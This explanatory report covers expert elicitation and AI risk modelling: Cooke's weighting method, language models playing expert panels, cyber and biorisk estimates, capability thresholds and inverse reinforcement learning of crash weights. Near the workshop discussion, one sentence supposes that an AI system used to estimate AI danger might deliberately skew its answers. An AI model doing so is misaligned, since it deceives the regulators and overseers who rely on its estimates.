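Averaging helps a great deal. In the same 33 panels, the equally weighted combination scored below 0.05 only once, even though most individual experts did. When overconfident experts disagree, their combined range is wide, which makes it much more likely to contain the truth.

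### Whether weighting experts helps

Colson and Cooke found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 panels when both were scored on the test questions used to set the weights. This is a weak test because analysts choose the weights to do well on those questions. Cross-validation is fairer because analysts set the weights with some of the questions and compare the two methods on the rest.

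In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen tested the method out of sample by removing one question at a time, setting the weights with the others, and predicting the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 panels, and a result at least that good would occur by chance 21% of the time. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke split the questions of 13 larger panels in half and used each half to predict the other. Later researchers tried other splits.

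| Test | Performance weighting did better in |
|---|---|
| Clemen, leaving out one question at a time | 9 of 14 panels |
| Cooke, predicting each half from the other | 20 of 26 tests |
| Eggstaff and colleagues (2014), every possible split | 45 of 62 panels |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% of questions to set weights and 20% to test | 26 of 33 panels |
| Cooke and colleagues, the same split with more panels | 42 of 49 panels |

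Cooke's group argues that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another puts it at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, a simple rule based on past accuracy gives them equal weight, and the combined estimate is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the first expert fits the remaining tosses better and gets four times the weight. The combined estimate for tails falls to 32%, which the analyst then tests on the missing tail. Removing a head lowers the estimate for heads in the same way, so each test moves the combination towards the wrong answer. The objection is sound, although the size of the bias in a real panel depends on how much one question changes the weights.

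With ten questions, testing on 20% of them leaves only two for each test. A well-calibrated expert has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two, so a miss is only weak evidence of poor calibration. Averaging over all 45 ways to choose the two questions makes the result steadier but doesn't add any new questions.

The weights can also be unstable. For a 2018 panel on ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from every possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them had weights ranging from zero to 100%, depending on which questions were used. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method in general, but not the particular weights in any one panel.

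*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that early comparisons may have favoured Cooke's method because they scored the combinations by calibration times information, the same product that sets the weights. Replying to a similar criticism in 2008, Cooke argued that weights based on a score don't necessarily do best on that score. Later comparisons test the combinations on different questions but still score them by that product.

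The choice of measure matters because the two parts of the product favor different weightings. In out-of-sample tests, Cooke and colleagues found an average calibration score of 0.54 for equal weighting and 0.43 for performance weighting. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Performance weighting scored higher on the product because its ranges were narrower. An investor may accept slightly worse calibration for a much narrower range, but a regulator who uses the 95th percentile as a cautious upper limit has less reason to, because a limit that is too low could let an unsafe system pass. For the regulator's purpose, equal weighting is at least as well supported as performance weighting.

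For single best estimates, most of the gain came from combining the experts' distributions instead of averaging their medians. Averaging the medians typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as using the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as using the median of the equally weighted distribution. By this comparison, performance weights reduced the error by only about 12% relative to equal weights.

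### What counts as a good expert

Clemen also asked whether the classical model rewards experts for reporting their real beliefs on each question. Colson and Cooke say it does so only over large sets of questions. Other scoring rules reward honesty on every question, but Cooke objects that they can score a badly calibrated expert above a well-calibrated one.

In Cooke's example, two forecasters each give the chance of rain for 1,000 days. Both say 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, the share of rainy days matches the forecast in each group, so it rains on 5% of the "5%" days. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second gets the better quadratic score, 0.835 against 0.665.

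The second forecaster is more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because their forecasts are never on the wrong side of 50%. But a risk model multiplies and adds the probabilities themselves, so it requires calibrated probabilities like the first forecaster's. Cooke's emphasis on calibration therefore makes more sense for safety calculations than for forecasting in general.

The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe criticized weighting more broadly in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (Bolger and Rowe, 2015). They argued, among other things, that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weighting avoids. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) repeats this point. A reply, also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objected that they had not used the public data on expert performance.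 Bolger and Rowe insisted in their rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), that only experiments could settle the matter. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shared some of their doubts about test questions but rejected their view that policymakers need a single combined estimate. If experts disagree because they believe different theories, an analyst can run the risk model once with each expert's numbers and see whether the decision changes.

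### From test questions to rare events

Test questions are usually about ordinary quantities, such as last year's fish catch or the price of food. A safety calculation may need the frequency of an event that happens once in 10,000 years at each plant, and nobody can check an estimate of that frequency in time to score the experts.

Some evidence suggests that skill carries over from one question to another. For each of the 49 panels, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each test question among the experts 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration score was in the top 5% of the shuffled results for 20 panels, whereas two or three would be expected if differences between experts were only luck. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

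This shows that some experts are consistently better on the test questions, but it can't show that they are better at judging a rare event unlike any of them. Skill seems to depend on the subject. In an early experiment at a technical training institution, teachers had better calibration and information scores than students on technical questions. But Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on general-knowledge questions, and that their scores on those questions don't predict their performance in their own field. They therefore recommend test questions as close as possible to the real ones. For a rare pipe break, that could mean asking about the known failure rates of smaller pipes.

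Even good test questions provide little evidence about extreme values. The calibration score counts a miss the same whether the true value is just outside the expert's range or a thousand times higher. A dozen questions are also far too few to show whether events that an expert calls one in 1,000 are that rare.

Overconfidence can do more damage here than on ordinary questions. Suppose an expert's median for the frequency of a pipe break is once in 10,000 years, with a 95th percentile of once in 1,000 years, and the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Its average, which determines the expected number of accidents, is then about once in 3,800 years. If the range should have been twice as wide on that scale, the correct average is about once in 200 years, almost 19 times as frequent, with the same median. An expert who makes this mistake on every question will capture the true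 value in 59% of their 90% ranges, a little better than the expert who captured five out of ten.

Colson and Cooke add that some questions may have no experts, because nobody can predict outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. Such questions would include how often pilots ignore a warning or how many criminals will attempt a new kind of attack.

### Language models as panel members

Human panels are expensive, and a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to replace both the experts and the person who summarizes their answers between rounds. In their usual setup, one model plays five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a security compliance officer. Each expert gives an estimate with reasons, reads an anonymous summary and revises the estimate.

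The panel of models first answered questions with known answers. The models saw how often various AI agents had succeeded on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and estimated the success rate of an agent whose result was hidden. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, the correlation between the estimates and the true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three sets of tasks. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the average success rate of the other agents would have given errors of 12 to 20 points.

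Most of this accuracy came from recognizing the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and tasks, the correlation was weak on one set and negative on the other two. The models therefore used relevant knowledge, but they might do worse on a system they know nothing about. The test used only one round of answers, so it doesn't show whether discussion between the simulated experts helps.

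The models' uncertainty ranges were much worse, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the task. Lorenz and Fritz had asked for "plausibility ranges", not 90% ranges, so these rates can't be compared directly with 90%. But an analyst who entered the ranges in a risk model as 90% ranges would understate the uncertainty.

Giving one model five personalities also produces less variety than five people would. In one test, different personas on the same model gave first estimates that differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and discussion reduced this to 0.5. Estimates from the same persona on the two models differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 after. Close agreement within such a panel is therefore poor evidence that the answer is certain. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead at the first round and at differences between models.

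They also compared the models with the human experts in three earlier studies, two on AI-assisted cyberattacks and one on sea level. The models mostly agreed with the humans near known values but diverged further away. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, while the human median was 120. By 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

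The models' speed makes it easier to find mistakes in the questions. In one of the cyberattack studies, the models' estimates of ransom payments were far too low. Their written reasons showed that most of the simulated experts had averaged over all successful attacks, including those in which the victim paid nothing. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask only about victims who paid, and the models' new estimates were much closer to the human ones. A human panel can misread a question in the same way, but bringing it back to answer again takes much longer.

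## Expert estimates in risk models of AI misuse

Incident reports rarely record what AI contributed to an attack, so calculating how much harm criminals could do with AI requires asking experts for many of the numbers. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, published a method for making such calculations. With outside researchers, it applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, and a language model playing several experts estimated it for the other eight.

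### From an attacker to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected loss from one kind of attack as a product:

`yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × loss per success`

The probability that an attack succeeds is also a product. The analysts divide the attack into steps that must all succeed, like the inputs of an AND gate in a fault tree, and multiply the steps' probabilities.

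Combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possible cyberattack scenarios, from which the modelers select nine, mostly of kinds that are already common. For each scenario, they first assign a value to every factor for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers no real help. These baseline values come mainly from incident reports and industry surveys.

Next they choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to represent AI capability, and rank its tasks by difficulty. They select about five tasks and, for each one, ask experts what value a given factor would have if that task were the hardest an AI system could solve and the attackers had full access to the system. A system counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. Finally, a program combines all the answers into a range for the yearly loss.

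The experts estimate each step's probability of success assuming the previous step succeeded, which allows for some dependence between steps. But the model treats the number of attackers as independent of the probability of success, although more criminals would probably try an attack that worked more often.

### The baseline for ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives the full baseline for one scenario, in which criminals copy and encrypt the files of a small or medium-sized company and demand a ransom.

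| Factor | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% |
| Loss per successful attack | About $0.8 million |

That makes 128 successful attacks and a loss of $102 million a year.

Some of the inputs are weak. The loss per attack consists of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for the ransom, which assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Data from two firms that track ransom payments support the 30%, but a survey of companies found that more than half had paid. The researchers derived the $550,000 from a reported average of $106,000, which they treated as a median and scaled up using the ratio of mean to median in earlier data. If the $106,000 was already a mean, the expected ransom per attack is only $32,000, but the yearly loss would fall by just 16% because recovery costs much more than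 the ransom. An error in the number of groups or attempts would change the yearly loss proportionally.

The researchers also compared the baseline with outside data. In the model, 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people thought to be in the business earned at the same rate, the total would be $600 million, fairly close to the $813 million that one tracking firm recorded for 2024. This is good evidence that the ransom total isn't wildly wrong. It is weaker evidence for the separate factors, since twice as many attempts with half the success rate would give the same total. The comparison also covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the modelled loss.

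In another check, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for those three, before sending them all to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

### Benchmarks as a measure of capability

The cyber study used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers chose these benchmarks partly because no AI system was yet close to solving every task.

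Some factors have little to do with either benchmark. For example, the researchers used Cybench to estimate the size of the ransom, while noting that ransom size probably doesn't depend much on the skills Cybench tests. An expert estimating how solving a competition puzzle would change a ransom payment has to rely almost entirely on judgement.

Another difficulty is that AI systems don't always solve the tasks in the order they are ranked. A system may solve the tenth task but fail the sixth, so the researchers have to approximate its level.

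Benchmarks also become too easy as AI systems improve. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in the results used for the study in late 2025. Once an AI system can solve every task, the risk model has no higher level to assign, so a much stronger successor would get the same estimated risk.

### Disagreement among the nine experts

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert faced about 50 questions per round. Each answer included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts followed the IDEA procedure, so they answered every question twice. To limit the work, the researchers didn't ask about factors whose baseline probability was 85% or more.

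The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. If a step already succeeds 70% of the time and two experts both think AI will help, their estimates can't differ by more than a factor of about 1.4. The number of attackers has no such limit, so one expert could expect it to double and the other could expect 20 times as many.

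A few answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and the researchers think the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task, from the easiest to the hardest.

The researchers couldn't measure calibration because they had no true answers, so they tested whether each of the nine experts was less certain, giving wider ranges, when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation between width and distance varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. An expert with a correlation near 0.08 was about as confident when disagreeing with the group as when agreeing. That suggests poor judgement of uncertainty, but it doesn't show who was right, and all nine could have been far from the truth.

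### How the spread multiplies

Modest disagreements between experts have a large effect when a risk model multiplies their estimates together. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one expert gives each step a 60% chance of success while another gives each 70%. The first expert's probability that the whole attack succeeds is 7.8% and the second's is 16.8%, more than twice as high. If the second expert also expects twice as many attackers and twice as many attempts per attacker, the two estimates of the yearly loss differ by a factor of almost nine.

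To combine the answers, the program picks an expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. It multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. Using one expert per run keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, so another expert's low ones don't offset them.

The published ranges come from simulated experts, which were five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists given to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For ransomware attacks assisted by the best AI of late 2025, the results were:

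| Factor | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Probability of success | 0.44% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $1.84 million | 7 |
| Total yearly loss | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

The total with every factor at its high end would be about 29,000 times the total with every factor at its low end. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined ratio is smaller. We can estimate it by taking the logarithm of each factor's ratio, squaring it, adding up the squares, taking the square root, and converting back from a logarithm. The result is about 200, almost exactly the ratio in the table.

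A range this wide makes it hard to apply a risk limit. The scenario would meet a limit of $500 million if judged by the most likely yearly loss, which was $103 million, but would far exceed it if judged by the 95th percentile.

The estimated effect of better AI was small by comparison. The most likely loss rose from $103 million to $196 million, less than double, for AI that solves every benchmark task. The comparison between these two estimates may be more reliable than either estimate alone, because some errors, such as one in the number of groups, would affect both.

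### Simulated and human experts

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. For example, if three quantities are each 54% lower, their product is 90% lower. The human experts' estimates sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates did.

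The way the program handles uncertainty also caused a strange result. In two of the nine scenarios, the calculated risk was lower with the AI of 2025 than with no AI. One reason was that the simulated experts thought unreliable tools would get in skilled attackers' way. The other was the shape of their ranges. For a quantity, the program assumes that

`mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6`

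Suppose the baseline estimate for the number of attackers is 10, with a range of 5 to 100, which gives a mean of 24. A simulated expert then predicts that AI will raise the number to 12, with a range of 8 to 16, which gives a mean of 12. The best guess has risen by a fifth, but the mean has halved, only because the expert left out the small chance of a very high number. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

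The model also leaves out defenders' responses to the new attacks and the possibility that safeguards on AI systems stop some attackers. The ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, so they may not cover a rare attack that costs far more than usual. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and their results support that advice.

### Forecasts of biological risk

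For biological weapons, the events being estimated are even rarer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a survey, published in 2025, of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first unconditionally and then under various assumptions about AI.

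| Assumption | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. Both groups expected AI to take until at least 2030 to reach the capabilities that raised the risk, and most experts expected them between 2030 and 2040. But by April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI had probably reached a second one of these capabilities.

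Taken literally, this means the experts' own estimate of the risk had already risen fivefold. But they may have assumed that an AI system with such a score would also be very useful in a real laboratory, and a later trial cast doubt on that.

The non-profit Active Site ran a trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use mid-2025 language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters in advance how many novices would complete all three tasks.

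| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work but made the worst predictions, and the median biosecurity expert was between them and the superforecasters in accuracy. The groups were small, so the differences could be partly chance.

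The results correspond to five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. The trial had too few successes to rule out that AI doubled the success rate, but it does rule out a rate as high as 27%.

Experts in the first survey underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, and most forecasters in the second overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. These errors are a problem for any risk model that uses benchmark scores to estimate real harm. If AI models in mid-2025 could match top virologists on the test and still give novices no measurable help, the connection between score and harm is much weaker than many experts assumed. It may strengthen with newer models, but the forecasters didn't expect this to happen quickly. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11%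 in 2030.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or deliberately, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, and the answers were closer together. If a future trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate would be 0.7%.

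Experience won't show which of these estimates is right, because a decade without such an outbreak is likely under either one. The chance is 97% if the risk is 0.3% a year and 86% if it is 1.5% a year.

### Where proposed limits come from

A limit on the risk from AI needs a definition of the harm as well as a probability, and surveys and laws define catastrophe very differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% over five years if current practices continued. That is nearly 5% a year, far above the 0.3% for an epidemic. But the survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. The paper describes its figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies,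 and warns that small changes in the definitions could change which risks exceed 10%.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets a much lower threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Each of these definitions implies a rough hazard weight, because it treats a number of deaths and a sum of money as equally serious.

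| Definition | Deaths | Financial loss | Loss equivalent to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Parry and colleagues | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

These definitions were probably not meant as exchange rates, but an analyst who adopts one also adopts its weights, which differ by a factor of 200.

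SB 53's definition specifies the size of the harm but not how probable it may be. Developers must assess such risks and publish their assessments. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, asks developers of the most advanced models to model and estimate systemic risks. It calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and researchers don't agree on what they are.

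Proposals for numerical limits draw on older industries. Murray and colleagues cite the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours as an example of what regulators can enforce once they have numbers. To apply an overall limit to AI, they would estimate each modelled scenario's share of the harm and give the scenario a corresponding share of the limit. They would then work out how effective safeguards must be to keep the scenario within its share, and test whether the safeguards are that effective.

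Suppose a regulator allowed $1 billion a year in losses from cybercrime and the ransomware scenario accounted for a tenth of them. The scenario's share of the limit would be $100 million, less than the baseline loss without any AI, so a workable limit would have to apply to the harm that AI adds. The regulator would also have to defend the estimate of one tenth, an assumption like aviation regulators' figure for the number of failure conditions.

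### Why developers use capability thresholds

Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks based mainly on capability thresholds. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must add safeguards or pause deployment.

Such thresholds are practical. A developer can run the same benchmark cheaply on every new model, but it can't observe how many criminals will use the model or how well their victims are protected. With these thresholds, the developer also doesn't have to publish a probability of mass death that nobody can check. Jackson and colleagues add that developers may keep quiet about risks they haven't yet reduced if disclosure could expose them to lawsuits.

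A capability threshold doesn't measure how large the risk is. A company whose threshold is "meaningful uplift" to someone making a weapon still has to decide how much help counts as meaningful. It also can't tell whether a safeguard that blocks 90% of dangerous requests is enough, because that depends on how much harm the other 10% could do.

### The case for and against numbers

Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed whether risk models could do better. The main argument for using numbers is that they help people find where they disagree and correct one another. An expert who thinks the ransomware model includes too many criminal groups can lower the figure of 10 and see how the result changes. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction such as a tenfold rise in losses can be proved wrong. If yearly losses stay flat, the modellers have to look for the mistake,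 whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is hard to refute.

Numbers also allow comparisons, which may hold even when the totals are badly wrong. Two models could give very different yearly losses and still agree on which of three safeguards would help most. That agreement is useful but not proof, since models can share a mistake. Comparisons can also fail when errors are much larger for some hazards than for others, which is why the Shuttle's risk rankings were wrong.

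The workshop's participants worried about false precision. A more detailed model requires more estimates, and where data are scarce, the extra detail may make the result less reliable. It also creates more dependencies to account for, since five factors form ten pairs that could be related and ten factors form 45. Most current models treat the factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others.

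Missing scenarios are a more serious objection when a risk model is used to show that a system is safe. A model that covers only some of the ways AI could cause harm gives something like a lower bound on the total risk. An estimate above the risk limit is a good reason to reject the system, but a system with an estimate below the limit could still be unsafe. The nine cyber scenarios are therefore better evidence for rejecting a system than for approving it.

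AI and its uses also change quickly. Most risk models describe one typical attack against fixed defences, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Participants generally preferred to revise a model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, as well as on fixed dates. But they doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up. Language models could produce new estimates faster, but that means using AI to judge the danger of AI, and a capable enough system might deliberately skew its answers.

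Jackson and colleagues don't expect any single model to solve these problems and suggest comparing several models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and having organizations independent of the developers check them. Researchers can test parts of a model of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, though not the whole model. The laboratory trial tested one step and replaced a forecast of 27% with a measurement of 5.2%, but researchers would have to repeat it as AI improves.

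## Rules and weights learned from human behaviour

A driver who waits for a safer gap in traffic gives up some time to avoid a crash, and that choice is some evidence of how the driver weighs the two. Inverse reinforcement learning methods calculate hazard weights from such choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward and an algorithm finds the behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

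Few people can say how many minutes of delay are as bad as a crash, but people trade delay against the risk of a crash every day. Engineers tuned the weights for ACAS X by hand, but they could instead record millions of these trades and learn the weights from them. Related methods learn rules, such as "don't enter the junction while someone is crossing", from demonstrations.

### Matching a model to the data

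The analyst needs a record of what people did, a Markov decision process that describes their situation, and an assumption about how people choose. Most methods assume that people usually pick the better option and make fewer mistakes when the difference between the options is larger. A rationality parameter sets how reliable they are. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best option.

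*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a widely used algorithm of this kind. It starts with a guess at the weights and solves the decision process to find how likely a person with those weights is to make each choice. It then calculates how often crashes, delays and anything else with a weight would occur, and compares these frequencies with the record. If the modelled driver crashes more often than the real ones, the algorithm raises the weight on a crash. It repeats these steps until the frequencies match.

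The method can predict behaviour well. In one study that Rawat and Rust cite, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes. Google Maps has used 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off time, distance, safety and scenery, which improved its route recommendations by 16% to 24%. But a route planner can work well with the wrong weights if they happen to predict the right routes. A safety specification needs the weights that people hold, because the system will encounter situations that the recorded drivers never did.

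### A driver who takes one gap in a hundred

Suppose a driver often meets the same kind of risky gap and takes it 1% of the time. Taking it leads to a crash with probability *p*, which is 1 in 10,000, and waiting costs 1 unit. If *w* is the crash weight and *β* the rationality parameter, the usual logistic rule is

`P(take the gap) = 1 / (1 + e^(β·(w·p − 1)))`

Setting this probability to 0.01 and solving for the weight gives

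`w = (1 + ln(99)/β) / p`

The analyst has to assume a value for *β*, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Assumed rationality parameter | Inferred crash weight | Predicted share of safer gaps taken (crash risk 1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 56,000 | 61% |
| 2 | 33,000 | 79% |

All three rows fit the 1% exactly. The more erratic the driver, the more strongly they must dislike crashes to take the gap so rarely.

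If the analyst also watches the driver at safer gaps, as in the last column, and the driver takes 61% of them, the two observations together fix the crash weight at 56,000 times the waiting cost, whatever value the analyst assumes for *β*. An analyst who assumes 0.5 will infer a crash weight of 112,000 and a waiting cost of 2, which lead to the same decisions as 56,000 and 1. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves more generally that, for noisily rational people, a wrong rationality parameter leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, as long as the rest of the model is right. The estimates in the table vary so widely because the analyst has seen only one kind of gap and fixed the waiting cost at 1.

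### What the driver believes

In the logistic rule, the weight and the crash probability the driver believes appear only as a product, which is about 5.6 when the rationality parameter is 1. A driver who believes the crash risk is 1 in 10,000 and has a weight of 56,000 would behave the same way as one who believes it is 1 in 100,000 and has a weight of 560,000. A tenfold error in the assumed belief therefore causes a tenfold error in the estimated weight.

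Analysts usually assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. It is dangerous if drivers underestimate the risk. Suppose a driver believes the crash risk is 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 10,000. The analyst mistakes this misjudgment for a preference and infers a weight of 56,000, a tenth of the real one. A self-driving car that applies this weight to the true risks will take any gap with a crash risk below 1 in 56,000. If the driver knew the true risks, they would want the car to wait unless the risk was below 1 in 560,000. Observing the driver at safer gaps doesn't correct the weight if the driver underestimates every risk by the same factor.

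The robot at the busy road would also choose differently, crossing at once with the inferred weight and waiting with the real one.

When analysts know what reward people are pursuing, they can use those people's choices to infer what probabilities they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server cares only about winning the game. The researchers could then infer how the players believed their choice of serve affected their chances of winning.

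### Different rewards that explain the same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the paper that introduced the field's standard formulation, describes every reward that could explain a given policy. The result assumes that the person always acts optimally, and that the analyst knows the whole policy, the transition probabilities and how much the person discounts later rewards. Even then, many rewards fit the policy, and a reward of zero everywhere always does because it makes every action equally good.

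If the driver in the example never took the gap, any crash weight above 10,000 would explain the behaviour. If the driver always took it, any weight below 10,000 would, including a negative one, which would mean the driver wanted to crash. Ng and Russell therefore choose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. They also favour rewards that are zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. For the driver who never takes the gap, the margin keeps growing with the crash weight. Without the preference for simple rewards, the algorithm would choose the largest weight allowed, so the engineer who set that limit would determine the number.

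Observing people who sometimes make mistakes narrows the range of possible rewards, because the frequency of a mistake indicates how much reward it loses. But some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. An analyst can add a reward at one step and subtract a slightly larger one at the next to offset discounting. Behaviour in the observed environment stays the same, but the altered reward may predict the wrong behaviour if the transition probabilities change. In an experiment that Rawat and Rust recount, a simulated four-legged robot trained by a popular imitation method failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. With a method designed to separate the reward from the training environment, the robot learned to crawl.

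Observing the same person in a second environment can remove this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant. For a driver, the two environments might be dry and icy roads. But the analyst still needs to know how the driver turns preferences into choices.

### Why unlimited data and simplicity are not enough

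Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the analyst knows how people choose. They assume the analyst knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and how the environment works, but not the person's "planner", their term for whatever turns the person's reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes.

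Any reward can provably explain any behaviour if nothing is assumed about the planner, the process that turns a reward into actions. A driver who nearly always waits may dislike crashes and choose sensibly, or may want to crash and be consistently bad at getting what they want. Watching the driver on more roads doesn't help, because both explanations fit there too. Whatever policy an AI system then chooses, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward consistent with the data.

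Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with such problems, does not solve this one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its reward adds only a few characters, so the driver who wants to crash is about as simple as the driver who doesn't. An even simpler explanation is that the driver has no preferences and follows a fixed list of actions. These results assume a programming language that needs little code for operations such as reversing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of human preferences is more complex than the absurd ones, citing evidence that human biases are numerous and hard to describe.

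The theorem is compatible with learning preferences from behaviour. People judge one another's preferences all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. An engineer can assume that drivers don't want to crash, and few people would object. It is harder to justify an assumption about how much of a driver's impatience is a preference and how much is a bias, and the size of the inferred weight depends on that assumption.

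### Small mistakes about how people choose

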